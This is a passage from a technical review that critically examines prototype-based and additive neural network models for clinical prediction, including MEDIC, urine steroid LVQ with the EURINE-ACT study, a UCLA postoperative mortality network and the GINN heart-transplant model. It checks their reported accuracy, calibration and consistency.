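Karolczak and Stefanowski show the ranges and prototypes that MEDIC learned from 312 patients with cirrhosis, of whom 125 died, 19 had a liver transplant and 168 had neither. Some of the range limits are close to clinical ones, such as the upper end of the lowest albumin range, which is 3.70 compared with a clinical lower limit of 3.5. Others are harder to defend. The two limits for prothrombin time, a measure of clotting, are 10.52 and 10.93 seconds. Both are inside the normal range of 10 to 13 seconds, so they mainly separate normal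 results from each other. The lowest copper range ends at −8.98, although copper levels can't be negative. They interpret this as the network switching off an unnecessary range.

They then follow one patient, for whom MEDIC predicted death. The patient had an enlarged liver, a bilirubin of 0.8, a cholesterol of 370 and a copper level of 42. These are the five prototypes with the highest similarity, checked against the patient's record:

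| Similarity | Conditions in the prototype | Conditions the patient meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.864 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.846 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.834 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.824 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.798 | 8 | 4 |

(The count for the first prototype assumes that a limit of 366 for the enzyme ALP is a misprint for 3,668, the limit given elsewhere in the paper.)

All five prototypes require a liver of normal size, which this patient did not have. The second also requires cholesterol of at least 667 and copper above 103. The patient meets only one of its conditions, the absence of spider-shaped blood vessels, yet the similarity is 0.846. A prototype with three conditions, two of which the patient meets, is not among the five.

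Two steps in the design allow this. First, the encoder can place two parts close together even when their conditions disagree, a weakness that Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated with photographs of birds. Second, the network compares each prototype with the closest of all the patient's parts, which may involve different predictors from the prototype's. The published explanation lists the prototype's conditions but not the part of the patient's record that matched the prototype. It also omits the weights of the linear layer, so a reader cannot tell which prototypes counted towards a prediction of death.

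A doctor can at least spot the mismatch here in a few seconds by comparing "liver not enlarged" with the record, whereas a user of ProtoPNet has to judge whether two patches of feathers look alike.

Another problem with the example is that four of its five prototypes include the number of days since the patient registered. In this dataset, the count stops at death, transplant or the end of the study, so nobody would know the total when making a real prediction. A model that uses it learns partly from the outcome.

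### MEDIC's scores

Karolczak and Stefanowski measured performance with the g-mean, the square root of the product of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model classifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for patients without it.

| Model | Cirrhosis, 312 patients | Kidney disease, 158 | Diabetes, 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.733 |
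| Random forest | 0.674 | 1.000 | 0.743 |
| XGBoost | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.745 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.738 |
| MEDIC | 0.689 | 1.000 | 0.737 |

These results show only that MEDIC is roughly competitive on small public benchmarks. Its lead on cirrhosis is 0.005, reported without an uncertainty estimate, and the smallest class has only 19 patients. The kidney task is too easy to distinguish the models, and on diabetes MEDIC beats only the decision tree. Karolczak and Stefanowski tuned each model over 100 trials to maximise this same score in cross-validation and do not mention a separate test set, so the figures are probably a little optimistic. The comparison also lacks logistic regression.

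The models have few enough prototypes to read. Tuning allowed up to 52 for cirrhosis, but many were duplicates, and the paper reports 14 unique ones, though two of these are identical as printed. The other two models had 10 and 8. Karolczak and Stefanowski leave testing the explanations with doctors to future work.

### Typical patients

A prototype can also be a whole patient, which avoids having to divide the record into parts. In *Predict and Interpret Health Risk Using EHR Through Typical Patients*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the network borrow information from similar, better-documented cases to help with patients who have few visits or many missing tests.

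Their network reads each laboratory test over time with its own small recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, and combines the results into a description of the patient. It groups the training patients by these descriptions and takes the patient nearest the centre of each group as a prototype. The grouping ignores outcomes, because patients of the same type can have different ones. Since the descriptions change during training, the team repeats the selection several times. For a new patient, the network calculates the similarity s to each of the K prototypes and forms

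s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + s_K h_K

where each h is a different mixture of the new patient's own data. A final layer turns this sum into a risk.

The AUROCs were:

| Model | Kidney failure, 662 patients | Sepsis, 40,336 | Intensive-care death, 21,139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing network | 0.830 | 0.955 | 0.863 |
| Typical-patients model | 0.848 | 0.965 | 0.871 |
| Same model, similarities only | 0.765 | 0.959 | 0.849 |

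The area under the precision-recall curve also improved on all three datasets, for example from 0.525 to 0.542 for intensive-care deaths. When the team cut the sepsis data to a quarter of the visits, the advantage over the best competing model grew to 6.8%, which supports the idea of borrowing information from similar cases.

The last row of the table matters most for interpretability because that version's prediction depends only on how much the patient resembles each prototype, as in ProtoPNet. It was the weakest model on the kidney data, behind six competing networks. The full model is more accurate because it adds back the patient's own data through the h vectors, which a reader cannot interpret. The typical patients therefore illustrate the full model's prediction but do not fully explain it.

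They can also mislead. For the kidney data, Yu and colleagues list six typical patients and describe the group of patients closest to each. The numbering seems to have gone wrong, because typical patient 0 is a 59-year-old man and group 0 is 88% female with an average age of 39. Pairing them by age and sex instead gives six sensible matches:

| Typical patient | Outcome | Average age of group | Men in group | Deaths in group |
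|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 42 | died | 39 | 12% | 10% |
| Man, 45 | died | 44 | 95% | 18% |
| Woman, 62 | survived | 58 | 14% | 35% |
| Man, 59 | died | 64 | 96% | 42% |
| Woman, 81 | survived | 73 | 7% | 56% |
| Man, 79 | survived | 75 | 78% | 76% |

If this pairing is right, the typical patient for the lowest-risk group died, and the one for the highest-risk group survived. A doctor who sees only the typical patient's record could conclude the opposite of what the data support. Showing the whole group's death rate next to that record would be safer.

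### Prototypes without an encoder

The best clinical evidence for prototypes comes from a much simpler method, learning vector quantization (LVQ), which compares patients directly on their measured values. Doctors often find a lump on an adrenal gland by chance during a scan. Most are harmless adenomas, but a few are adrenocortical carcinomas, which are curable only if surgeons remove them early. Carcinomas tend to produce steroid hormone precursors, which pass into the urine.

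Arlt, Biehl and colleagues (2011), in *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Biomarker Tool for Detecting Malignancy*, measured 32 steroids in the urine of 102 patients with adenomas and 45 with carcinomas. They took the logarithm of each value and expressed it in standard deviations from the average of 88 healthy people. Their model has two prototypes, the typical profiles of an adenoma and a carcinoma, and assigns a patient to the closer one.

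Biehl, Schneider and colleagues (2012), in *Matrix Relevance LVQ in Steroid Metabolomics Based Classification of Adrenal Tumors*, give the mathematics. The distance between a prototype w and a patient x is

d(w, x) = (w − x)ᵀ Λ (w − x)

where Λ is a learned table of weights. Its diagonal entries say how much each steroid matters and add up to 1. The other entries let pairs of steroids matter jointly. Training adjusts both the prototypes and Λ to reduce the sum, over all patients, of

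(d_same − d_other) / (d_same + d_other)

Here d_same is the distance to the prototype of the patient's true class, and d_other is the distance to the prototype of the other class. The ratio is negative when the model classifies the patient correctly.

Take an invented version with two steroids, weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and no joint weights. The adenoma prototype is at (0.5, 0), the carcinoma prototype at (2.5, 2), and a patient at (2, 1). The distances are

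- to the adenoma: 0.7 × 1.5² + 0.3 × 1² = 1.875
- to the carcinoma: 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.475

so the model predicts a carcinoma. If that is correct, the patient contributes (0.475 − 1.875)/(0.475 + 1.875), or −0.60, to the training sum.

With a single prototype per class and a shared Λ, the squared terms in x cancel when one distance is subtracted from the other. In the example, the difference is

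d(adenoma) − d(carcinoma) = −5.4 + 2.8x₁ + 1.2x₂

This score is linear, as in logistic regression. A reader can exactly describe the model either as a comparison with two typical patients or as a weighted sum of steroid levels.

Learning the distance greatly improved the AUROC. Biehl and colleagues report 0.873 when all steroids counted equally, 0.928 with a learned weight for each, and 0.965 with the full table. Two steroids that were nearly useless individually were informative as a pair. With the full table, sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the patients into 90% training and 10% test. With only the nine most useful steroids, both were 88%.

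Logistic regression was only slightly worse on those nine, as expected from the algebra, but it failed to converge on all 32. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) reports two practical advantages of the prototypes on the same data. A support vector machine, a standard black-box method, needed about 31 reference patients where LVQ needed two prototypes, and LVQ can leave a missing measurement out of the distance calculation.

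An important weakness of the study is that the cancer had already spread in 36 of the 45 patients with carcinoma. The review *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?* objects that metastatic cases are not a real diagnostic challenge. Arlt and colleagues partly answer this objection by finding that metastasis did not noticeably affect the steroid profiles, but only nine patients with carcinoma had no metastases, so they could easily have missed a difference. They also disclosed a patent application on the method.

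### The EURINE-ACT study

Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*, tested the method prospectively, on patients who enrolled before anyone knew their diagnosis. They first retrained the algorithm on 139 earlier patients, using 15 steroids and a faster laboratory technique. Between 2011 and 2016, 21 specialist centres recruited 2,169 adults with a newly found adrenal mass. The team excluded seven centres that had favoured patients with suspicious-looking tumours, which would have distorted the estimate of how well the test works in ordinary use. The final analysis covered 2,017 patients from 14 centres in 11 countries, 98 of whom had a carcinoma.

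The laboratory did not know the diagnoses, and the treating doctors did not see the steroid results. The algorithm put each patient in one of three groups:

| Steroid result | Intended chance of carcinoma | Patients with carcinoma | Other patients | Actual share with carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | over 65% | 83 | 157 | 34.6% |
| Moderate risk | 10–65% | 13 | 655 | 1.9% |
| Low risk | under 10% | 2 | 1,107 | 0.2% |

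With only high-risk results counted as positive, sensitivity was 84.7% (95% confidence interval 76.0% to 91.2%) and specificity was 91.8%. The AUROC was 0.946, close to the 2011 result, with many more patients and a different laboratory technique, so the method separates the two kinds of tumour well.

The probabilities attached to the groups were much too high, probably because carcinomas made up 29% of the training patients but only 5% of the study patients. A high-risk result multiplies the odds of carcinoma by 10.4, which raises a 29% probability to about 81% but a 5% probability to only about 35%. A hospital with a different mix of patients would have to recalculate these probabilities before using them.

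The steroid test was most useful in combination with scans. Tumour size and density on a CT scan together flagged 247 patients, 95 of whom had a carcinoma. Also requiring a high-risk steroid result reduced the false alarms from 152 to 25, but it moved 14 carcinomas out of the highest-risk group, 12 of them to moderate risk. Adding the steroid test could prevent unnecessary surgery, since by the team's criteria 245 of the 563 patients who had an operation did not need one. The study could not show that it does, because doctors never received the results. *The Landmark Series*, a 2025 review of how to manage these tumours, presents the test alongside imaging. *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Novel Tool* (Chortis, Bancos and colleagues, 2019) examines its use for detecting carcinomas that return.

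A model with two prototypes must assign every patient to one of them, even a patient who resembles neither. In 65 patients, the mass was a cancer other than adrenocortical carcinoma, and only seven of them received a high-risk result. The test can therefore show that adrenocortical carcinoma is unlikely, but it cannot rule out other cancers.

EURINE-ACT provides much stronger evidence than any benchmark, but it concerns diagnosis. The patient already has the tumour when they collect the urine, and the test identifies what it is. Predicting whether a healthy person will become ill, or whether a patient will die, is a different task. The result also provides little evidence about networks like MEDIC, because the steroid model has no encoder.

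### Attempts to predict future disease

Rana, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare*, apply a relative of the steroid method to health checks. Their demonstration system, ProtoPal, uses the first check-up of 92,174 people at a Japanese hospital and learns healthy and diseased prototypes for each of 17 diseases. To score a person, it widens a sphere around them until it contains prototypes of both kinds, then computes

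risk score = (sum of 1/distance for the diseased prototypes inside) / (sum of 1/distance for all prototypes inside)

With diseased prototypes at distances 1 and 2 and a healthy one at 4, the score is 1.5/1.75, or 86%. Adding another diseased prototype at distance 2 would raise the score to 89% even if the disease were no more common, so the score is a ranking and should not be read as a probability.

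ProtoPal had a higher AUROC than Cox regression, the standard model for time until an event, on 12 of the 17 diseases. For type 2 diabetes, it scored 0.855 against 0.817. Its score was much lower for some others, such as bleeding around the brain (0.710 against 0.830) and chronic kidney disease (0.751 against 0.807). Rana and colleagues do not report any uncertainty or how they divided people into training and test sets, so these differences are hard to judge.

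The system also simulates what would happen if a person adopted the habits of the nearest healthy prototype. In one example with an invented person, the diabetes score falls from 91.4% to 47.0%. The simulation is trained on a single check-up per person, so it has no data on what happens when someone changes their habits. People with healthy habits may differ in many other ways, so the drop, like the low death rate of asthma patients, is not a treatment effect.

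In a larger clinical study, *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence‐Driven Multigene Assay Decision‐Support System*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) combine a prototype network with three kinds of boosted trees to predict whether an early but aggressive bladder cancer will return or progress. The model uses 27 genes and four clinical predictors. The ensemble is a black box, so nobody can read its prediction from the prototypes. The team trained it on 395 patients and tested it on 340 others, and reports that it outperformed the risk groups in current guidelines by more than 10 percentage points. They call the test external, but only 119 of the 735 patients came from outside the main hospital, so at least 221 of the test patients came from the hospital that supplied most of the training data.

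### What a resemblance tells a doctor

In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) point out that a doctor can learn what matters from a list of important predictors, and can also see from a prototype which past patients the new one resembles. They prefer prototypes that are real patients, because the doctor can then open the patient's record.

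The doctor learns more if the model also shows how the two patients are alike. MEDIC names the conditions in each prototype, although the match may not depend on them. The typical-patients model gives only one overall similarity, so the doctor has to guess whether it comes from age, kidney function or the pattern of missing tests. In the steroid model, the distance is a sum over steroids and pairs of steroids, so the doctor can see which measurements bring a patient close to the carcinoma profile.

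A prototype generally does not show how risk changes as one predictor changes. If the bilirubin of MEDIC's cirrhosis patient rose from 0.8 to 3.4, the prediction would stay the same because both values are in the middle range. At 3.5, every part that includes bilirubin would change, and the encoder would move each one by an amount that depends on the part's other conditions. The two-prototype steroid model is an exception because its score is linear.

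*ProtoNAM* (2024) puts prototypes inside an additive model instead. The network for each predictor learns reference values along that predictor's range, which help the risk curve follow local detail. The first layers capture the main shape of the curve, and later layers refine it. A doctor can read how risk changes with a predictor such as bilirubin, but each prototype is a value of one predictor rather than a patient whose record the doctor could open.

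## Deaths after surgery: an additive network at one hospital

Machine-learning researchers tested most of the additive networks described so far on public benchmarks. In *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network*, Lee, Samad and colleagues (2021) built one from the records of the UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles. At the end of an operation, it predicts whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. They hoped it would help doctors identify patients who need more care after surgery.

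### The patients and the network

The data cover 59,985 operations under general anaesthesia between March 2013 and July 2016. The team randomly assigned 80% of them to training and 20% to testing. Of the 47,988 training patients, 389 died (0.8%), and of the 11,997 test patients, 87 died (0.7%).

The team took 46 predictors from an earlier study of the same patients, including age, blood loss, drug doses, the highest and lowest blood pressures, and the ASA score, an anaesthetist's rating of the patient's health from 1 (healthy) to 6 (brain-dead). The team also added the hours under anaesthesia, the minutes that mean arterial pressure spent below each of six limits, and 33 codes for the type of surgery. That makes 86 predictors, but the paper's list adds up to 96 because it also includes ten averages of vital signs. The model evidently used some of these averages, since its published curves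 include them.

Each continuous predictor has its own network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Its output passes through tanh, an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, and the final layer multiplies the result by a learned weight. With a weight of 0.5, for example, the predictor can never add or subtract more than 0.5. Each network has 151 adjustable numbers, compared with 6,401 for each network in the standard neural additive model. Yes-or-no predictors get a single coefficient, as in logistic regression.

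Because deaths were so rare, the team counted each one 100 times as heavily as a survival during training.

### Ahead on AUROC, behind on average precision

Lee and colleagues compared the network with logistic regression on the same predictors, with and without the surgery codes. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Additive network, with codes | 0.921 (0.895–0.95) | 0.176 (0.109–0.26) |
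| Logistic regression, with codes | 0.912 (0.879–0.94) | 0.207 (0.127–0.30) |
| Additive network, without codes | 0.912 (0.883–0.94) | 0.197 (0.124–0.29) |
| Logistic regression, without codes | 0.906 (0.873–0.94) | 0.217 (0.136–0.31) |

In both comparisons, the network has a higher AUROC but a lower average precision. This can happen because the two measures depend on different parts of the ranking.

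Pairing each of the 87 patients in the test set who died with each of the 11,910 who survived gives about 1.04 million pairs, which all count equally towards the AUROC. If five of the patients who died moved from around 3,000th place in the ranking to around 1,000th, the AUROC would rise by about 0.010, slightly more than the network's lead with the codes. Average precision would rise by only about 0.003, because even at 1,000th place, most of the patients ranked above them survived.

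Suppose the top 13 places hold three patients who died, followed by ten survivors. Moving the ten survivors ahead of the three who died lowers average precision by 0.029, nearly the whole gap between the two models with the codes, but lowers the AUROC by only 0.00003. So the network may have been better at moving patients who died out of the low-risk part of the list, while logistic regression may have put slightly more of them at the very top. A hospital with a few spare intensive-care beds would care most about the top of the list.

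Neither lead is well established. The intervals overlap almost completely, though a real difference is still possible because both models ranked the same patients. An interval for the difference itself would be a better test, but Lee and colleagues don't report one. Both comparisons also use the same 87 deaths, so their agreement adds little evidence. The team chose the network's settings by AUROC, which may have helped it on the measure where it led.

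The surgery codes are not available immediately after an operation, so a hospital that wants a prediction then would have to use the version without them, which has an AUROC of 0.912.

### Reading one patient's contributions

Lee and colleagues list the ten largest contributions for two test patients who died. These are the figures for the first:

| Predictor | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
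| Arterial line (a catheter that measures blood pressure continuously) | yes | 0.993 |
| ASA score | 4 | 0.939 |
| Lowest diastolic pressure | 22 | 0.269 |
| Age | 81 | 0.259 |
| Average diastolic pressure | 68 | 0.234 |
| Phenylephrine (a drug that raises blood pressure), rate at the end | 45 | 0.191 |
| Phenylephrine, highest rate | 45 | 0.176 |
| Lowest mean arterial pressure | 30 | 0.122 |
| Average heart rate | 95 | 0.104 |
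| Average diastolic pressure, last ten minutes | 74 | 0.060 |

The final layer adds these contributions to an intercept and converts the total to a probability with the logistic formula, so the contributions are on the log-odds scale. The arterial line multiplies the predicted odds of death by 2.7 (e^0.993), the ASA score by 2.6, and the lowest diastolic pressure by 1.3.

These multiples compare the patient with someone whose contribution from that predictor is zero, but it is not always clear who that is. Lee and colleagues don't mention centring the curves, but they say they rescaled every predictor to an average of zero. If this included the yes-or-no predictors, a patient without an arterial line gets about −0.22 instead of 0, and having the line multiplies the odds by about 3.4.

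Comparing patients avoids this problem. The second patient was 69, and age contributed 0.094. The first patient's twelve extra years therefore add 0.165, which raises the odds by 18%. This is a small effect for twelve years, perhaps because the ASA score and other predictors already reflect how ill older patients are.

Overlapping predictors make the list harder to interpret. This patient's final phenylephrine rate was also the highest, so the same number appears in two entries. Together the entries multiply the odds by 1.4, but how that effect is divided between them means very little.

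The ten contributions add up to 3.35, which multiplies the odds by 28. We can't calculate the patient's risk from this alone, because the paper doesn't give the intercept or the patient's other contributions, some of which may be negative. The model's output would be 34% if these missing terms added up to −4, and 2.5% if they added up to −7.

Even the full sum would overstate the risk of death, because counting each death 100 times makes the predicted odds roughly 100 times too high. A patient with a true risk of 1% would get an output of about 50%. Subtracting the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, from the log-odds would largely correct this without changing how patients rank.

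The group had the same problem with an earlier, unrestricted network, described in Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Developing Predictive Models for Risk of Postoperative Complications and Hemodynamic Instability* (2019). Its training data contained so many slightly altered copies of the deaths that they made up about 45% of the cases, and its predicted risks were far too high. A correction reduced its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for a survival), from 0.0352 to 0.0071. But giving every test patient the same risk of 0.73% would score 0.0072, so a low Brier score is weak evidence that the predicted risks are accurate when deaths are this rare. The 2021 paper doesn't report calibration, and a hospital would have to recalibrate the additive network before showing its risks to doctors.

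### Curves that point in unexpected directions

The network can fit patterns that a single logistic-regression slope cannot. For example, its curve for average mean arterial pressure in the last ten minutes shows risk rising both below and above about 60.

Other curves are harder to explain. Fewer hours under anaesthesia add to the predicted risk, although longer operations would be expected to be more dangerous. The curve crosses zero near 3.9 hours, which was the second patient's time and contributed 0.001. Lee and colleagues suggest that very long operations were rare and that patients who died may not have spent much longer under anaesthesia than the others, but this would explain a flat curve better than a falling one.

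Correlation with other predictors is a more likely cause. Longer operations usually involve more fluid, more urine and more blood loss, which are separate predictors. For a given blood loss, a shorter operation means that the patient lost blood faster. Surgeons may also cut an operation short when a patient becomes unstable. Either explanation could produce the curve even if a longer anaesthetic doesn't protect patients.

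The diastolic curves also look contradictory. Risk rises as the lowest diastolic pressure falls, but also as the average increases. In the first patient, an unremarkable average of 68 multiplies the odds by 1.3. Lee and colleagues conclude that different summaries of the same vital sign are not interchangeable, that a curve may not reflect physiology, and that changing a predictor may not reduce a patient's risk.

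This is sensible, but the overlap between the two predictors allows a more specific explanation. Suppose that the real danger is a sudden drop in pressure, and that each unit between the average and the lowest value adds 0.01 to the log-odds. The effect is then

0.01 × (average − lowest) = 0.01 × average − 0.01 × lowest

An additive model would show this as a rising curve for the average and a falling curve for the lowest value. Together, the curves give 0.46 for a patient with an average of 68 and a low of 22, and 0 for a patient who stays at 68 throughout. On this reading, the curves are correct only as a pair, and a doctor who looked at the average alone might wrongly conclude that higher diastolic pressure is dangerous.

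The opposite directions could also be an artefact of concurvity, where the model can shift effects between overlapping predictors. Eighteen of the listed predictors describe blood pressure, and some nearly determine others. Mean arterial pressure, for instance, is roughly the diastolic pressure plus a third of the difference between systolic and diastolic.

Lee and colleagues don't report the correlations between predictors, so we can't tell from their results whether the effect of pressure drops is real or an artefact. Retraining the model without the average pressures would help. If the lowest-pressure curve then changed a lot, its published shape would be weak evidence about the effect of low pressure by itself. A heat map of the lowest and average pressures together would show directly whether the gap between them matters, but the team left out pairs of predictors to keep the explanations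 uncluttered.

There is some evidence that removing the averages would not reduce accuracy much. When the group cut the predictors of its earlier network from 87 to 45 by dropping averages, medians and similar summaries, the AUROC did not fall. For another model, Lee removed predictors whose correlation with others exceeded 0.9. Doing the same for the additive network would have made its curves easier to trust.

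Treatment decisions affect the curves too. Anaesthetists are more likely to insert an arterial line in very ill patients, and Lee and colleagues warn that omitting the line would not necessarily save anyone. But they suggest that doctors could use the blood-pressure curve to set a target, keeping mean pressure between 50 and 80. This goes beyond the evidence, because very ill patients may also have abnormal pressures however well anaesthetists treat them. Only a study that changed the pressure could show whether the target helps.

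### Comparison with an unrestricted network

The 2021 paper relies on the earlier unrestricted network rather than a new one. That network had four layers of 300 units and used the same division into training and test patients. With 46 predictors, it had an AUROC of 0.91 (0.88–0.93), and logistic regression had 0.90 (0.87–0.93). The additive network had an AUROC of 0.912 without the surgery codes.

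The additive constraint therefore did not visibly reduce performance, but this is a weak test of it. The additive network had extra predictors, which may have made up for some loss. Logistic regression's AUROC was also within about 0.01 of both networks', so nonlinear effects and interactions seem to matter little for AUROC on this task. The group had already used these test patients to compare sets of predictors and kept the ASA score partly because it improved the results, so the test scores may be slightly too high.

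### Deaths in intensive care

Brás-Geraldes, Papoila and Xufre (2019), researchers in Portugal, had already used an additive network to predict deaths in intensive care. Lee and colleagues report that it reached an AUROC of 0.83 with 19 predictors, including vital signs, laboratory values and other illnesses. This is close to the neural additive model's 0.830 on MIMIC-II.

An earlier doctoral thesis by Geraldes (2016), *Aplicação das Redes Neuronais Aditivas Generalizadas à Medicina*, describes a smaller version. It used data from 996 intensive-care patients, 359 of whom died, and four predictors recorded at admission: systolic pressure, heart rate, potassium, and whether the patient was on a ventilator. The additive network had an AUROC of 0.738 (0.704–0.771), compared with 0.744 for a conventional additive model with smooth curves and 0.731 for logistic regression. Letting the network learn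 how to convert the sum of the curves into a probability, instead of using the logistic formula, raised the AUROC only to 0.745.

In the thesis, Geraldes refitted the network to resampled patients and drew a 95% band around each curve. The risk of death was lowest at potassium levels of 3.4 to 4.0 and rose on both sides, but the band excluded zero only above 5.1. The apparent danger of low potassium could therefore be due to chance, which the curve alone does not show. Lee and colleagues describe no such bands for the UCLA curves, though they would have been especially useful for the diastolic pressures.

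### Tests at other hospitals and in later years

Because the team divided the UCLA patients at random, the test patients came from the same hospital and the same years as the training patients. Training on the earlier operations and testing on the later ones would at least have shown whether the model still predicts well when practice changes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that practice varies between hospitals and over time, and that other hospitals might have to retrain the model. They were working on tests with newer UCLA data and with other institutions, and they planned to study later how doctors use the contributions.

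No such test of the additive network appears to have followed. UCLA lists a 2026 paper on predicting deaths after surgery, *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, but the rest of its title resembles the title of a 2019 paper by Hill and colleagues about a different model. That model uses only information available before surgery. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model* predicts the same outcome in 173,990 operations from two databases, using a new network that tracks each patient's measurements during the operation.

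## Survival after heart transplant: an additive network across registries

In *Predicting heart transplant outcomes using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe GINN (Generalizable Interpretable Neural Network), a network similar to the one at UCLA. It predicts whether a heart transplant recipient will die within a year. They trained it on the American transplant registry and tested it on patients from two European registries and a Chinese hospital. In principle, these tests provide much stronger evidence than a test at one hospital, but many of the published figures contradict each other or earlier work.

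### Nine predictors and a loss with three parts

The team chose GINN's nine predictors in advance, based on earlier risk models:

- the recipient's age, and whether they have non-ischaemic cardiomyopathy (heart muscle disease not caused by blocked arteries)
- whether the recipient needed a ventilator, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, or ECMO (a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs) before the operation
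- the donor's age, history of high blood pressure, and creatinine, a blood test of kidney function
- the ischaemic time, which is how long the heart goes without a blood supply

GINN is a neural additive model with one small network for each of these predictors and no pairs. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ · (calibration error) + α · (total size of the output weights)

The calibration error compares predicted risks with observed death rates in groups of patients. If 100 patients have predicted risks of about 20% and 14 of them die, that group's gap is about 6 percentage points. The last term is a Lasso penalty, which can remove a predictor by flattening its curve.

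Removing the Lasso penalty lowered the AUROC only from 0.827 to 0.824. A sum of nine curves is just as readable without the penalty, although Zhou and colleagues write that removing it "abolished interpretability".

### What the curves show

The curve for the recipient's age is U-shaped, with higher risk for the youngest and oldest patients. Risk rises steadily with the donor's age, although the model's design does not require this. Risk also rises steeply when ischaemic time exceeds 210 minutes.

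ECMO has the largest effect among the yes-or-no predictors, with an odds ratio of 7.20. Because the model is additive, we can check this against a published example. GINN predicted a risk of 26.7%, or odds of 0.364, for a 58-year-old man on ECMO and a ventilator whose new heart had an ischaemic time (time without blood supply) of nearly four hours. Dividing the odds by 7.20 gives 0.051, so his risk without ECMO would be 4.8%. That is about half the average risk, despite the ventilator and the long ischaemic time. His diagnosis might lower his risk a great deal, or the 7.20 might be a raw comparison of patients with and without ECMO, but the paper doesn't make clear which.

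### The published results

Zhou and colleagues compared GINN with an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and two established heart transplant models. IMPACT is a points score that uses only the recipient's characteristics. IHTSA averages ten neural networks with 43 inputs each. The AUROCs on American patients were:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GINN | 0.827 |
| EBM | 0.774 |
| IHTSA | 0.773 |
| IHTSA, recalibrated | 0.755 |
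| IMPACT | 0.643 |

The EBM's score comes from the description of a graph in the paper's journal version, which also gives the recalibrated IHTSA a score of 0.789 instead of 0.755. GINN's lead over the EBM is surprising because both are additive models. On the MIMIC-II intensive-care data, an EBM and a neural additive model differed by only 0.005.

The paper also gives two different sets of external results:

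| Test patients | Number | AUROC in the abstract | AUROC in the results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| American registry | 15,200 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Eurotransplant | 3,061 | 0.789 | 0.770 |
| Scandiatransplant | 1,546 | 0.776 | 0.750 |
| Jiangxi Provincial People's Hospital | 14 | 0.821 | 0.804 |

The abstract describes all four as external validation, but the American registry also supplied the training data.

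When the team removed the four donor-related predictors, the AUROC on American patients fell only to 0.793. This is hard to believe because only 2.4% of the patients transplanted from 2019 to 2024 were on ECMO and 1.4% on a ventilator, so for nearly everyone the reduced model's predictions could differ only by age and two yes-or-no predictors. Even with an odds ratio of 7.20, ECMO alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.54 if 10% of patients died, because so few patients were on it.

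### Too many patients

According to the abstract, the American data cover 144,979 patients. The team excluded recipients under 18, donors under 15 and patients with less than a year of follow-up, which left 81,327. It trained GINN on the 45,927 patients from 1994 to 2013 and kept the later ones for testing.

Both totals look too high. A count of 144,979 over 31 years averages about 4,677 transplants a year, but *Revolutionizing Donor Heart Procurement* gives 4,545 for the United States in 2023 and fewer in the two years before. The eligible group includes 20,200 adults from 2014 to 2018, or 4,040 a year, whereas *Cardiac Transplantation* gives 2,764 adult transplants in 2016. The larger total might include people on the waiting list who never received a heart, but Zhou and colleagues don't say so.

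### Death rates that don't fit

About 10% of American recipients die within a year of the transplant, so the team used SMOTE to give the network more deaths to learn from. SMOTE creates artificial patients by mixing the values of real ones. Two patients who died at 50 and 60 might produce an artificial patient who died at 54.

This oversampling inflates the predicted risks, as counting each death 100 times did at UCLA. If half the training patients die, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of about 50%. The calibration term in GINN's loss doesn't help if the team calculated it on the oversampled patients, because it then matches the predictions to the artificial death rate. Zhou and colleagues describe no correction, yet they report nearly perfect calibration.

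Their calibration figures also conflict. For Scandiatransplant, the ratio of expected to observed deaths is 0.91, so the model predicted too few deaths, but the calibration intercept is −0.12, which by the usual definition means the predicted risks were too high. On American patients, the Brier score is 0.115. Giving every patient the same 10% risk would score 0.09, and a well-calibrated model can't do worse than that.

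The classification results suggest a very different death rate. On American patients, Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 80%, a precision of 82% (the share of flagged patients who died) and a recall of 80% (the share of deaths that the model flagged). Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die. The model flags 80 of them and raises about 18 false alarms, so it makes 38 mistakes and its accuracy is 96%. For the accuracy to be 80%, about 530 of the 1,000 patients would have to die. (This assumes that precision and recall refer to deaths, as recall does in the paper's other tests.)

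The confidence intervals point the same way. A standard formula gives the expected margin of error for an AUROC from the numbers of deaths and survivors:

| Test patients | Reported margin | Expected if 10% died | Expected if half died |
|---|---|---|---|
| American registry | ±0.006 | ±0.013 | ±0.007 |
| Eurotransplant | ±0.018 | ±0.031 | ±0.016 |
| Scandiatransplant | ±0.021 | ±0.044 | ±0.023 |

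One possible explanation is that artificial deaths also got into the test data, which could raise the AUROC because artificial patients can be easy to recognise. For example, mixing a patient on ECMO with one who is not might give an ECMO value of 0.4, which no real patient has. However, Zhou and colleagues write that they oversampled only the training set, and reporting mistakes could also have produced these figures. Someone would have to rerun the analysis to find out.

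### What 14 patients can show

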